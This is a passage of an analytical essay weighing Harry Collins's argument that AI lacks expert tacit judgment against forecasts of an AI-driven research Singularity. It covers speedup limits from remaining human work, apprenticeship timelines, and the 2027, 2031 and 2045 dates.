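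According to Collins and Thorne, language models miss the conversations in which experts form their judgments partly because the models are "not invited into the forums". An AI company can give its own models access to all the messages, code reviews and shared documents in which its researchers discuss experiments. It could avoid the loss of control that Collins and Thorne fear by letting its model interact with only a few hundred colleagues, which fits Collins's view that "a better socialisation is a narrowly restricted socialisation".

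An experiment by Collins and colleagues this year shows how quickly a model can adopt a group's views, although they meant it as a warning. For each of two topics, physicists spent about ten hours choosing ten papers from viXra, a website for unorthodox science. Collins and colleagues gave the papers to a version of ChatGPT and told it to treat them as authoritative and not compare them with mainstream work. It then gave fluent answers that the physicists marked at or near zero.

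The model was following instructions, which is very different from having a physicist's judgment. But a laboratory could supply its own best records just as easily. A model that adopts whatever it receives would risk adopting the laboratory's mistakes too.

If machines have to learn by taking part in conversations, they can learn only at human speed. Collins divides human socialisation into family life, school and professional training, and he thinks a machine may need something like a family upbringing to develop a moral compass. A machine that started now, went through all three stages at that speed and finished a doctorate at 28 would be ready in 2054. If it needed only five years of professional training, it would be ready in 2031. A company would have to do this only once, because it could then copy the machine.

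The copies would still need to keep learning, because scientists in fields like gravitational-wave detection acquire tacit knowledge throughout their careers. A new model might catch up within days if it could learn from records of its predecessor's conversations. But if every model had to learn in person from the beginning, no generation could be shorter than the time that took, which would rule out the ever-shorter generations that Ord's mathematical singularity requires.

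Machines may also be able to replace judgment with extra computation, as they did in chess. Collins recalls that Dreyfus thought grandmasters saw the board as a whole in a way that computers could not match. To win, computers needed to look only a little further ahead than they already did. People had assumed that a computer could be sure of winning only by calculating every line to the end of the game, which would take a machine many times bigger than the universe. Similarly, a company without an expert who can pick the one good idea out of 20 can test all 20, using up to 20 times the compute. This is practical for small experiments but not for full-scale training runs.

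### The limit set by human work

Suppose Collins is partly right, and people have to keep doing some of the research. If machines do a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process speeds up by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

| Share of the work that machines do faster | 5 times faster | 20 times faster | 100 times faster | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
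| 50 percent | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90 percent | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99 percent | 4.8 | 16.8 | 50 | 100 |

Once machines are fast, their share of the work matters more than their speed. If machines do 90 percent of the work at 20 times human speed, research goes 6.9 times faster. Making the machines five times faster raises this only to 9.2, while increasing their share to 99 percent instead raises it to 16.8.

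METR estimates that AI alone has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times faster, which is within even the lowest of these limits. A speedup of that size requires AI to accelerate at least 41 percent of the work, and people could still do the other 59 percent forever. The estimate therefore doesn't refute Collins.

A speed-up in research is also harder to sustain if its size is limited. Suppose that software efficiency initially doubles every six months without AI, and that each doubling slows further progress by 29 percent (a β of 0.5 in the growth models). Machines then make research ten times faster, but never more than that. If staff and compute stayed constant, efficiency would rise a hundredfold in about 16 months. By then the growing difficulty would have cancelled the tenfold gain, and progress would be back at its original pace and still slowing. For progress to keep accelerating, machines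 would have to take over more and more of the human work.

The formula may underestimate how much machines speed up the work, because companies can hire more people for the work that machines can't do, and people and machines can work at the same time. It may also overestimate the speedup, because machines that produce 20 times as many results give people more to check, so the human part takes longer.

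Companies might also hand work over to AI systems too early. Collins worries that machines will "socialise us", meaning that people will gradually adopt the machines' standards without noticing. A company racing its rivals might let an AI system choose experiments before the system can choose them well. Records of how much work the system leads would then show rapid automation, even if research had not sped up.

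### Blocked, delayed or narrowed

Collins's critique could affect the Singularity in three ways:

| Effect | What would have to be true | Observations that would favor it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks it | AI research needs judgment that machines can't acquire, and extra compute can't replace it | People's share of the work stops shrinking for several generations of models, even when the models have access to a laboratory's conversations |
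| Delays it | Machines can acquire the judgment, but only by taking part in research for months or years | Agents that have worked with a team for a year choose better experiments than new copies of the same model |
| Narrows it to checkable fields | Machines need the judgment only where nobody can check results quickly | Mathematics and programming keep accelerating, while fields such as the study of pandemic lockdowns stay at their old pace |

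If models trained only on text soon chose research questions as well as leading scientists do, the critique would not affect the timing.

The evidence so far fits the narrowing best. AI systems have proved famous conjectures, while research agents have abandoned good ideas too early and drawn sweeping conclusions from weak results. An AI company could test for a delay by comparing experienced agents with new ones. A permanent block has the least support, even from Collins. He and Thorne describe themselves as "analysts not prophets", and he told Richards that a breakthrough would require people to understand that the task is "to make social machines", which implies that a breakthrough may be possible.

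A Singularity limited to checkable fields could still include a feedback loop, because much of AI research is checkable. Machines might become far better at mathematics, programming and chip design while remaining poor at judging politics or each other's ideas. This would not meet Good's definition, which covers every intellectual activity, or Clark's, which covers scientific progress as a whole. It could still be dangerous, since a system that is much better than people at writing software is probably also much better at breaking into computers.

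### The critique against 2045 and 2026

Kurzweil's date of 2045 is 19 years away. Collins's argument concerns current techniques and their gradual improvement, so it is weaker for later dates. Of the apprenticeships considered here, only a complete upbringing at human speed would take too long to finish by 2045. Kurzweil also expects people to merge with computers, and those people would already have grown up in a society. The slow improvement in hardware prices is a bigger problem for his date than the lack of socialisation.

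The critique also does little to weaken the claim that the Singularity began in 2026, because people still do much of the work. Most of AI's contribution at Anthropic comes from people working with it, so the systems can draw on human judgment. If "begun" means only that change is speeding up, as it does for Altman and Stripe, it doesn't matter whether machines have tacit knowledge. If "begun" means that machines already run the process by themselves, the companies' own accounts are enough to refute the claim without Collins's theory.

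His argument matters most for forecasts of the next few years. The AI Futures team expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Such a system would have to work alone and could not rely on human colleagues' judgment, so by the end of that year it would need judgment of its own or enough compute to do without it. If acquiring that judgment takes even a two-year apprenticeship that has yet to begin, the forecast will be wrong, but a singularity in 2045 will still be possible.
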